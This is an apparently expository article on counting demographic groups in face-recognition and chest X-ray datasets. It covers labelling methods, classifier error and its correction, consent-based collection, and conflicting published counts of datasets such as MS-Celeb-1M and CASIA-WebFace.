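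Discarding faces whose labels are disputed makes the labels cleaner, but it removes some of the people who are hardest to classify. A classifier will therefore probably be more accurate on FairFace than on the unfiltered photos an auditor wants to count.

A majority vote also can't correct a bias the annotators share. According to research Khan and Fu cite, people's racial identity affects how they classify others, and observers agree less about faces that are neither White nor Black.

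### Country of birth

In their tests for NIST, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity on photos from immigration records. Country of birth comes from a document, so it doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion. It works well for countries where most people share similar ancestry, but badly for countries such as Brazil or Britain. People from a single country can also fall into several of the usual categories. Khan and Fu point out that people from Northeast India, for example, may have features that are more common in East Asia.

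Errors of this kind usually make groups look more alike than they are. If a tenth of the people born in one country have the ancestry typical of another, comparing the two countries tends to understate the difference between the ancestry groups.

### Skin-tone scales

Dermatologists developed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, using a patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. They started with four types and later added two darker ones to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Schumann and colleagues report that critics still find the scale skewed towards light skin. The newer Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and covers a wider range.

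With more tones, annotators have more chances to disagree. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same Monk tone for only 38.8% of images, although they were within one tone of each other for 88%. The intraclass correlation was much higher, at 0.939 (1 is perfect agreement), because it penalises near misses only slightly. A count of people with a single tone, such as tone 5, is therefore unreliable. Counting people in broad light, medium and dark bands is safer, although those near the boundaries may still be put in the wrong band.

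Annotators from different places may also read the scale differently. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the same portraits. In the examples they describe, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans tones 5 to 7. The difference was significant for only three images, and testing dozens of images separately produces a few such results by chance. But a larger study with crowd workers in five regions found systematic differences, and the researchers recommend using annotators from several regions and having more of them rate each image.

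*Skin Deep* (2023) found that annotators agreed more on skin tone when they saw a whole face than when they saw only a patch of skin. A face gives them more context, but it may also lead them to judge tone by apparent race.

Measuring colour from pixels avoids annotators altogether. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan( (L − 50) / b ) × 180/π

Here L is the lightness of the skin pixels and b is their position on a scale from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. But the formula measures the colour in the photo, which changes with lighting and camera settings. The angle is also a poor substitute for race. When Kärkkäinen and Joo calculated it for FairFace, the values for White and East Asian faces overlapped too much to separate the two groups.

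### Labelling millions of faces with a classifier

Few auditors can afford to have people label ten million photos, so most use a classifier. A detector first finds the faces. The classifier, a neural network, then gives each face a score for every group, and the auditor counts the face under the group with the highest score. Faces the detector misses are not counted, so if the detector misses one group's faces more often than others', the count understates that group's share.

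The FairFace classifier is a standard 34-layer network that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on their own photos. They tested it on faces from tweets, news outlets and a collection of protest pictures, using crowd workers' labels as the correct answers. It matched the workers' race label for 81.5% of faces on average, but the results varied greatly by group:

| Group | Tweets | News photos | Protest photos | Average |
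|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Black | 70% | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| East Asian | 71% | 89% | 70% | 76% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Indian | 49% | 69% | 65% | 61% |
| Southeast Asian | 47% | 15% | 51% | 38% |
| Latino | 31% | 27% | 17% | 25% |

The overall figure is high because roughly 60% of the test faces were White. For Latino faces, the classifier disagreed with the annotators three times out of four.

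DiveFace, another source of training labels, has three ethnic groups, which its makers assigned partly by hand and partly with software. Serna, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination*, report that classifiers reach up to 98% accuracy on these groups. Their task is easier than that of FairFace's classifier, so this accuracy doesn't show that they are better. Serna and colleagues chose only three groups to maximize the differences between them, and one group combines people with origins in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Bangladesh, so confusing Nigerians with Bengalis doesn't count as an error. *SensitiveLoss* uses the same groups, so it cannot give separate African and Indian shares for MS-Celeb-1M.

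Accuracy can also vary within a group. Gong, Liu and Jain (2019), in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, warn that a race classifier may work better for one gender than for the other. The count for a whole racial group could then be about right while the counts for its men and women are wrong. Averaging the predictions over several photos of each person reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Khan and Fu found that classifiers disagreed about some people's race in photo after photo.

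### How classifier errors change a count

Sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier's errors for a group. Sensitivity is the share of the group's members that the classifier assigns to the group, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it leaves out.

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 people in a dataset belong to a group, and a classifier identifies members with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It finds 4,500 of the 5,000 members and wrongly adds 2,850 (3%) of the other 95,000 people. An auditor using these labels counts 7,350 people and reports a share of 7.35% instead of 5%. Of the people counted, 39% do not belong to the group.

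The size and direction of the error depend on the group's true share:

| True share | Counted share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 7.35% |
| 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 46.5% |
| 80% | 72.6% |

The classifier overcounts small groups and undercounts large ones, so the dataset looks more balanced than it is. If two groups make up 5% and 95% of the dataset, the effective number of groups is 1.22, but the classifier's labels give 1.30. A group absent from the dataset would still appear to make up 3% of it.

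If the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator recovers the true share:

true share = (counted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0735 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0435 / 0.87 = 0.05, or 5%.

The formula works only if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the audited dataset as on the images used to measure them. If specificity on the audited dataset is 95% instead of the assumed 97%, the classifier assigns 9.25% of the dataset to the group, and the formula gives 7.2%. If specificity is 99%, the formula gives 2.8%. For a small group, specificity matters more than sensitivity because nearly everyone in the dataset is outside the group and could be added to it by mistake.

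Such differences occur in the FairFace results, where the classifier's sensitivity for Indian faces was 69% on news photos and 49% on tweets. If Indians make up 5% of the faces in a collection of tweets and specificity is 99%, an auditor who corrects the count with the news-photo sensitivity gets 3.5%. Specificity also depends on who else is in the dataset. A classifier that often mistakes Middle Eastern people for Latinos will wrongly label more people as Latino in a dataset with many Middle Eastern people.

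To correct the counts for several groups, the auditor needs a full table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for every other. The correction becomes unstable when the classifier misses most members of a group. With 25% sensitivity and 97% specificity, an error of one percentage point in the counted share changes the corrected share by about 4.5 points.

A safer approach is to have people check a random sample of the faces that the classifier put in each group. This measures the classifier's errors on the dataset itself, although the result still depends on the annotators' judgement.

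### Objections to fixed racial categories

All these corrections assume that each face has a correct category. Khan and Fu object that datasets rarely define their categories, and that each category covers hundreds of ethnic groups. The common categories of Black, White, Asian and Indian leave out the indigenous peoples of the Americas, have no obvious place for people from the Middle East or North Africa, and cannot describe anyone of mixed ancestry.

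They also tested whether the same four group names mean the same thing in different datasets. They trained one classifier on each of four datasets: FairFace, RFW, BFW (a balanced set drawn from VGGFace2) and LAOFIW (faces labelled by ancestral origin). Each classifier matched the labels in its own dataset better than those in the other three on average, although the FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace. Agreement fell most for the BFW classifier, from 90% on its own dataset to an average of 72% on the others, and less for the FairFace classifier, from 86% to 81%.

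Classifiers trained on different datasets may disagree about race because the datasets contain different kinds of faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, despite having far less training data. They conclude that the datasets apply conflicting rules about race. The test doesn't fully establish this, because the thirds of one dataset also share a source and a style of photo.

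The four classifiers agreed more on some groups than on others. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. When Khan and Fu collected faces from eight ethnic groups, the classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) but much less on Filipinos (0.47), and more on Gambians (0.89) than on Ethiopians (0.58). Each group had fewer than 50 photos, so the exact values are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that "Asian" and "Black" in these datasets mostly cover faces that fit a narrow stereotype, so high agreement isn't necessarily a good sign. A dataset could have a large Asian share but include very few Southeast Asians.

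People treat others according to the race they perceive, and an auditor who drops racial categories cannot find out whether a system does the same.

### Continuous labels

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, propose recording how strongly a face resembles each group. They added a layer with four outputs (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian) to a trained face-recognition network, and trained only that layer, using the labels in BUPT-Balancedface. For each photo, the layer gives four probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.6 Indian, 0.3 Caucasian, 0.1 African and 0 Asian.

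A person's score for their labelled group is the average over their photos:

person's score = (1/M) Σ (photo's score for the labelled group)

where M is the number of photos. The group's score is the average over its members. Neto and colleagues also tried versions that add up the scores, so that people with more photos count for more.

The groups in BUPT-Balancedface have equal numbers of people but different average scores, with Asians scoring highest. The researchers evened out the averages by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average. None of the first 3,500 people they removed were Asian. Some low-scoring people appeared to be mislabeled, and others could plausibly belong to more than one group.

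To test whether the scores matter for recognition, Neto and colleagues removed half the people in one group at a time from the training data and retrained a network. Accuracy on African test faces was 92.8% when they kept the highest-scoring Africans and 90.0% when they kept the lowest-scoring. The difference was 0.9 points for Indians and almost zero for Asians and Caucasians. The scores are therefore informative for two of the four groups, at least for this network.

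As the researchers acknowledge, a high classifier score means that a face is easy to sort into one of the dataset's groups, not that it represents the group well. The classifier was also trained on the four categories that its scores are supposed to improve on. The scores are therefore not a neutral measure of ancestry. If a dataset's "African" category is too narrow, an Ethiopian may get a low score, and removing low-scoring people would make the dataset even narrower.

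### Collecting labels with consent

Another way to improve the labels is to ask the people in the photos for them. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe FHIBE, a Sony AI collection of 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to the use of their photos and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The researchers asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because gender identity can be more sensitive, and for ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries.

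FHIBE is for testing models, and its labels also cover details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera, which can suggest why a model does worse on one group. Three face-recognition models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", and the researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. This is a correlation, but they could not have found it with only gender labels.

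The collection is small for studying combinations of attributes, because its 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone have a median of nine images. Images from Africa make up 45% of the collection and images from Europe 4%, so it is neither balanced nor representative by location.

Collecting data this way is expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept just over a third of them, so each usable image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and software cost about $450,000 more. At $30 an image, a training set the size of MS1MV2 would cost about $174 million.

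Payment can also make self-reports less reliable. Vendors paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave participants a reason to misrepresent themselves or submit someone else's photos. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online for photos of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of those people, which suggests that about 3.5% of the remaining participants were still suspect. The removed images more often showed older people and people with lighter skin, so the removal also changed the make-up of the dataset.

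Privacy law limits what auditors can collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about ethnic origin and health, and to biometric data used to identify people. An organisation needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process this data. The rules may also apply to ethnicity inferred from a photo, because the result is still information about someone's ethnic origin.

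FHIBE's consent forms follow the GDPR for participants everywhere. Anyone can withdraw and keep their payment, and Sony then tries to replace their photos with those of a similar person. These changes can alter the group shares, so an auditor needs to note which version they counted. Sony publishes disability, pregnancy and country of residence only as totals, because attaching them to individual photos would expose the people in them. Outside researchers therefore can't use FHIBE to check whether a system makes more errors on disabled people.

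## What counts of face collections have found

*SensitiveLoss* has the broadest count of face collections made with a classifier. It covers thirteen collections by sex and three ethnic groupings (in percent):

| Collection | Images | Caucasian men | African or Indian men | Asian men | Caucasian women | African or Indian women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRVT 2018 | 27M | 48.4 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
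| MS-Celeb-1M | 8.5M | 52.4 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| MegaFace | 4.7M | 40.0 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 30.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| VGGFace2 | 3.3M | 45.9 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 30.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| VGGFace | 2.6M | 43.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 38.6 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| YouTube Faces | 621K | 56.9 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 20.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| CASIA-WebFace | 500K | 48.8 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 33.2 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| CelebA | 203K | 33.9 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 41.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
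| PubFig | 58K | 49.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| UTKFace | 24K | 26.2 | 21.5 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| IJB-C | 21K | 40.3 | 11.8 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| LFW | 13K | 58.9 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| BioSecure | 2.7K | 50.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 36.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 46 | 10 | 5 | 29 | 6 | 4 |

On average, about three quarters of the faces in a collection are Caucasian and 9% are Asian. These averages weight every collection equally, so the 2,700 images in BioSecure count as much as the 27 million in FRVT 2018, a NIST test set. Weighting by number of images lowers the Asian share to 6%.

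To label the faces, the researchers trained a standard 50-layer network on 12,000 people from DiveFace, with equal numbers from each of the six groups. It classified over 97% of 20,000 labelled CelebA images correctly. That is accurate enough to show that most faces are Caucasian, but the shares of the smallest groups are much less certain because even a low error rate can inflate them.

Because the table combines African and Indian faces, a reader can't tell how few Indians there are. Wang and colleagues counted them separately (again in percent):

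| Collection | Caucasian | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 84.5 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| VGGFace2 | 74.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 76.3 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| LFW | 69.9 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| IJB-A | 66.0 | 17.0 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

In MS-Celeb-1M, Africans outnumber Indians by more than five to one. Wang and Deng report that East Asia and India together supply 8% of the faces in common training sets but have 44% of the world's population.

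The Caucasian grouping is broad too. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) reports the FairFace classifier's labels for 1,558 CelebA faces: 54% White, 21% Middle Eastern, 10% Black, 6% Latino, 5% East Asian, 3% Indian and 1% Southeast Asian. The White and Middle Eastern shares add up to 75%, the same as the Caucasian share of CelebA in *SensitiveLoss*, so FairFace's classifier would probably label many of those Caucasian faces Middle Eastern.

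### Conflicting counts of the same dataset

Independent counts sometimes agree very well. VGGFace2 is 59.8% men in *SensitiveLoss* and 59.7% in the count by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*

For MS-Celeb-1M, the *SensitiveLoss* figures add up to about 72% men. Albiero and colleagues counted MS1MV2, the cleaned version, which no longer has the information needed to link people to the original collection. They ran a gender classifier on every image and assigned a person a sex if at least 75% of that person's images got the same label. This gave 59,563 men, 22,499 women and 3,680 people unassigned. Men are 73% of the people with a label, and even if everyone unassigned were a woman, women would be only 31% of the total. Women's share of the images, 34%, is slightly larger than their share of the people because they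 average 84 images each and men average 63.

However, de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022) write in *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* that over three quarters of the people in MS-Celeb-1M are female. They did not count the people in the dataset. The claim appears in a short description of training sets, in a paper about how well recognition systems work with poor lighting, covered faces and similar conditions.

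The error may come from the original paper, in which Guo and colleagues say that their list has more females than males. That list contains one million celebrity names from Freebase, an online database of facts, and the comparison covers only the people whose sex Freebase recorded. The photos show only the 100,000 people on the list whom web pages mention most. Alternatively, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues may have swapped the sexes.

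The name list has probably misled others. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) describes MS-Celeb-1M as having one million people and about 100 million images, ten times the actual numbers.

The published figures for CASIA-WebFace also conflict. Its Caucasian share is 84.5% according to Wang and colleagues, 82.0% in *SensitiveLoss* and 80.5% in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023). But *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a figure of 63.4% from another paper. The paper it quotes put 7.4% of people in an "other" category, which is too few to explain the difference, and found 14.4% Asians where the other three counts found 3% to 5%. A share of 80% to 85% has better support because three teams with different classifiers arrived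 at it. A reader who saw only the 63.4% would think the dataset much more diverse than one who saw only the 84.5%, which *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) repeats.

Anyone who reuses such a figure should find the original count and check whether it covers names, people or images, and which version of the dataset was counted. The choice of categories can also affect the figure. LFW is 78% Caucasian in *SensitiveLoss*, which uses three groupings, and 70% in the count by Wang and colleagues, which uses four. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a White share of 66% using FairFace labels, which have separate categories for Latino and Middle Eastern people.

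### Why celebrity collections are unbalanced

Training a recognition network takes many correctly named photos of each person, and search engines can supply these mainly for famous people. Guo and colleagues ranked a million people in Freebase by how often they appear on the web and collected photos of the top 100,000. Over 90% of the million appeared in fewer than 30 documents, while the most famous appeared in over a million.

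There is some evidence that this cut-off removed women and Indians. If Guo and colleagues are right that women outnumber men on the long list, the ranking favoured men, who are over 70% of the people with photos. The evidence is more direct for Indians, because Wang and Deng could not find enough of them in MS-Celeb-1M but found the rest of the 7,000 they needed on the long Freebase list.

People's professions probably also affect the share of men in a collection, as Guo and colleagues suggest. VGGFace, which took its names from the film database IMDb, is 52% men, and CelebA, another celebrity collection, is only 45% men. But film and television add an age imbalance between men and women. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) found that the women in a set of IMDb photos tended to be younger than the men. Albiero and colleagues saw the same in VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, where subsets with more men had fewer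 people aged 16 to 29 and more aged 50 to 69.

Fame cannot fully explain the racial imbalance, because MegaFace, a collection of Flickr photos, is also 70% Caucasian. But it is closer to balance by sex, at 57% men, and has the largest Asian share of the thirteen collections.

### Collections built to be balanced

Wang and colleagues selected the four equally sized racial groups in RFW in two ways. They chose Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in Freebase. They chose Caucasians and Africans with Face++, a commercial program that estimates race from a photo, and accepted a person only if most of their photos received the same estimate. The Caucasian and African groups therefore leave out people whose race the program could not estimate consistently, while the Asian and Indian groups may include them. Selecting by nationality would also probably exclude an American of Indian descent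 from the Indian group, whereas Face++ could place a Black American in the African group.

The groups in BUPT-Balancedface have equal numbers of people but not of images. Counts differ on whether Indians or Asians have the fewest images, and *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) supports the count in which Indians have the fewest.

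They also found that faces fill more of the picture in the Indian and Asian photos than in the African and Caucasian ones. This may be because Wang and Deng downloaded photos of about 5,000 of the 7,000 Indians and 2,000 of the 7,000 Asians separately through Google. A network trained on this dataset could therefore treat groups differently because of how the photos look, even with equal numbers of people.

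FairFace was designed to have equal shares of seven racial groups, and *SensitiveLoss* lists it as 45% Caucasian, 28% African or Indian and 27% Asian. These figures are consistent if White, Latino and Middle Eastern people all count as Caucasian, since three of seven equal groups make 43%. FairFace is less balanced by age. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared five face datasets and found that even the two best, FairFace and UTKFace, had too few children under three and people aged 70 or over, as well as too few Southeast Asians. FairFace doesn't record who is in each photo, so it can't be used to train or test a recognition system.

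DiveFace and DemogPairs balance sex as well as ethnicity. But DiveFace has only about five images per person, so a network can learn little about how one person's face varies. DemogPairs has 18 images per person but far fewer people.

Merging categories can also lead to incorrect shares being reported for a balanced dataset. *SensitiveLoss* lists both RFW and BUPT-Balancedface as one third Caucasian, one third African or Indian and one third Asian. Each dataset has four equal groups, so the combined African and Indian share should be one half, and the Caucasian and Asian shares one quarter each.

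### The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M

MS-Celeb-1M is no longer available from an official source, and according to Huber and colleagues neither is VGGFace2. Atzori and colleagues link the removal of several face databases to the GDPR and to criticism that the people in them had not consented.

Fabris and colleagues list MS-Celeb-1M as retracted but still available, and note that it is the source of RFW and the BUPT datasets. All of RFW's photos come from it, so researchers who test fairness with RFW are using photos from a withdrawn collection. Atzori and colleagues wanted to reduce the need for photos of people who had not consented, but they trained on BUPT-Balancedface and tested on RFW.

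Using RFW also carries the technical risk of testing a network on people who were in its training data. Wang and colleagues removed people from RFW who also appear in CASIA-WebFace or VGGFace2. But if a network was trained on MS-Celeb-1M or MS1MV2, its training data may include people in RFW, unless its developers removed them.

### Newer training sets

*WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the largest public successor, used the celebrity method on a bigger scale. It combined the million names from MS-Celeb-1M with three million from IMDb and searched for photos on Google. The team downloaded 200 images for each of the top 10% of people and only 25 for each of the bottom 40%, so the top 10% accounted for about 31% of the downloads. Cleaning reduced the collection to WebFace42M, which has 42 million images of two million people. The team published its make-up by race as a chart,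 without exact shares.

The cleaning could have changed those shares. Zhu and colleagues used a network trained on MS1MV2 to compare people's average embeddings. If two people had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, they deleted the one with fewer photos. In Wang and Deng's CASIA-WebFace network, the angle between an Asian person and the nearest other person averaged 55.3 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.57. Applied to that network, the rule would delete many distinct people as likely duplicates. Zhu and colleagues' network had far more training data and probably separated Asian faces better, but a difference between groups could remain.

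The number of photos per person also varies widely in these collections. *ScoreMix* (2025) reports that in WebFace4M, a tenth of WebFace42M, it ranges from 1 to 1,497, with a median of 11. In CASIA-WebFace, it ranges from 2 to 802, with a median of 27. A few hundred heavily photographed people could therefore make up a large part of a small group's images.

Zhu and colleagues built a test set by hand and encouraged their annotators to balance it. Of its 2,225 people, 45% are Caucasian, 29% East Asian, 20% African and 6% from other groups, and 62% are men. The set is much more balanced than older test sets that researchers still use. Karpukhin and colleagues found that AgeDB-30, a common test of recognition across ages, is 88% White. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) added labels by hand to 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a collection for testing face detectors, and found 45% women but a large White majority.

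Karpukhin and colleagues also measured the balance of four collections of real photos used for image generation. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares, which is the largest possible entropy minus the dataset's entropy and is zero when all groups are the same size. Averaged over age, race and sex, the divergence ranged from 0.45 for FFHQ, a set of 70,000 Flickr portraits, to 0.58 for CosmicMan-HQ. If they used natural logarithms, the effective number of groups in FFHQ is typically about 64% of the number listed, and in CosmicMan-HQ about 56%.

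### Synthetic faces

Researchers now also train recognition networks on computer-generated faces, partly to avoid using photos without consent. The programs that generate the faces still learn from real photos, and *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that many of these came from the web without consent. Huber and colleagues, and Atzori and colleagues, used classifiers to count several of the resulting collections (in percent):

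| Collection | White | Black | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 80 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| SFace-60 (generator trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 80 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| FFHQ (real) | 67 | 11 | 8 or 15 | 15 or 8 |
| USynthFace (generator trained on FFHQ) | 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Syn_10K_50 (generator trained on FFHQ) | 71 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| ExFaceGAN (generator trained on FFHQ) | 62 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
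| DCFace (generator trained on FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace) | 83 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| IDiff-Face | 74 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The FFHQ row has two options because Huber and colleagues print 14.85% for both Asians and Indians, which makes the shares add up to 107%. One of those two shares should be about 7.6%.

The three synthetic sets that Huber and colleagues counted have nearly the same Black and White shares as the real photos used to train their generators. Atzori and colleagues found a larger difference in ExFaceGAN, where 141 of the 10,000 people were classified as African, although its training photos, FFHQ, are about 11% Black. The generator may produce a smaller share of Black faces than it was trained on, but the two teams used different classifiers, so part of the gap could come from the labels.

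Some imbalances are larger in the synthetic datasets than in the real ones. CASIA-WebFace is 55% men, while SFace-60 is either 61% or 67% men (Huber and colleagues give both figures). People aged 60 and over make up 4.0% of FFHQ but 0.6% of USynthFace and 0.2% of Syn_10K_50.

Images of one synthetic person may not all show the same demographic group. Huber and colleagues found that, on average, 95% of a person's images in CASIA-WebFace received that person's most common sex label, compared with 71% in the synthetic dataset Syn_10K_50, whose makers blended identities to get more variety. Counting male and female images in Syn_10K_50 is therefore more meaningful than counting men and women.

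Developers can set a face generator to produce equal numbers of faces from each demographic group. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for SynthFaces, which has about 150,000 images of 15,000 synthetic people and a divergence of 0.048 from equal shares. HyperFace-10k, a synthetic set made without this control, has a divergence of 0.49, about the same as sets of real photos. These scores are based on labels from the FairFace classifier, so they measure the balance of assigned labels, which can be wrong. Latino, for example, is one of the classifier's least reliable categories.

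SynthFaces was even closer to balance before its makers removed flawed images and people who looked too similar. Filtering raised the divergence for age from almost zero to 0.12. The lookalikes were concentrated in combinations of age and race that were rare in the real photos used to train the generator, so removing them shrank some of the groups the project was meant to enlarge.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tried naming the groups in prompts to Flux.2, a general image generator. This reduced its divergence from 0.89 to 0.10, but the faces became more alike. The average cosine distance between each face and the one most similar to it fell from 0.26 to 0.20, compared with 0.75 for the method behind SynthFaces.

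## What counts of chest radiograph collections have found

Auditors of chest radiograph collections can often count demographic groups directly from hospital records, which most auditors of face collections cannot do. This works only if the collection's makers published those records, and most makers leave out race.

### What collections and product tests report

*Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers 23 public collections with 105 to 371,858 images each. Nineteen collections include patients' ages, 18 include their sex, two include race or ethnicity, and one includes insurance status, which in the United States is a rough sign of income. Seventeen link such details to individual images. Two give only totals, which researchers cannot use to compare a classifier's errors between groups.

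Documentation was worse for data used during the pandemic. In *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024) reviewed 192 datasets used for medical AI in that period. Only 43% reported age, and under 25% included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. Some contained unacknowledged old chest X-rays of children. If a dataset's healthy images show children and its COVID-19 images show adults, a classifier can score well by recognising children. Counting images by age and diagnosis would reveal this association, but only if the dataset includes ages.

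Hospitals buy finished products, so tests of those products matter as well. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. In 392 of them (72%), the researchers gave the number of patients in at least two groups by sex, age or race. Only 77 studies (14%) gave both the size of the groups and the product's results for each:

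| Attribute | Studies with group sizes | Studies with group sizes and results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

The figure for age is low partly because studies that gave only the patients' average age did not count. Studies of chest X-ray products reported results by group more often than most, in 24 of 79 cases. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies report more results by group, or that manufacturer-funded studies report fewer.

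An overall result leaves room for large differences between groups. Sensitivity, for a disease classifier, is the share of diseased patients it detects. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

Reported sensitivities for Lunit Insight CXR, a widely studied chest X-ray product, average 84%, and women make up an average of 47% of the patients. In the worst case, where every missed case is a woman, the sensitivity for women would be 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the worst case is a sensitivity of zero. These figures assume that each group's share of the diseased patients equals its share of all patients, which may not be true.

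Many test sets are also too small to compare groups. Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets too small to compare the sexes. Suppose a product detects 95% of tuberculosis cases in one sex and 85% in the other. Their method requires about 140 tuberculosis patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If a tenth of the people tested have the disease, that means testing about 1,400 people of each sex. A gap half as large would require about four times as many.

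Regulatory files also rarely include demographic information. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan and found none with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that only 3.6% of US regulatory files on medical AI devices disclose race or ethnicity.

### Sex, age and race in the main collections

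The four main collections are all fairly close to balance by sex:

| Collection | Men | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 56.5% | all 112,120 images |
| CheXpert | 59.4% | 223,413 images |
| PadChest | 50.5% | the 86,448 training images used by Sourget and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | 47% | 94,067 frontal images of 44,642 adults |

The ChestX-ray14 figure comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, and the MIMIC-CXR figure comes from *RoentMod*. In the 13 collections for which Yi and colleagues could find the sex split, men averaged 55.2%, ranging from 47.8% to 69.7%.

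Some of the datasets that researchers use to test tuberculosis products are less balanced by sex. In the review by Walston and colleagues, the share of men in datasets with more than 1,000 patients ranges from 45%, in a study from Lesotho and South Africa, to 74%.

Age differs much more between collections. Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, counted the images in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert by age and sex. Adding the sexes together gives these shares:

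| Age | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 18–39 | 27.4% | 14.0% |
| 40–59 | 43.8% | 31.0% |
| 60–79 | 23.1% | 38.9% |
| 80 and over | 1.0% | 16.0% |

People aged 60 or over account for 24% of the images in ChestX-ray14 and 55% in CheXpert. The total variation distance between the two collections by age is 0.31, which means that 31% of the images in one would have to change age band to match the other. The distance by sex is only 0.03. The age difference may come from the hospitals, since ChestX-ray14 was collected at the National Institutes of Health, whose hospital treats people taking part in research, while CheXpert was collected at Stanford, a general hospital.

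Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, divided ChestX-ray14 by both sex and age, with the age groups split at 60. Older women were the smallest of the four groups, with 9.6% of the images. Only 511 images are of women aged 80 or over. According to *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, 4.7% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have the pneumothorax label. If the label is equally common among these oldest women, about 24 of their images have it, and any error rate based on so few would be very uncertain.

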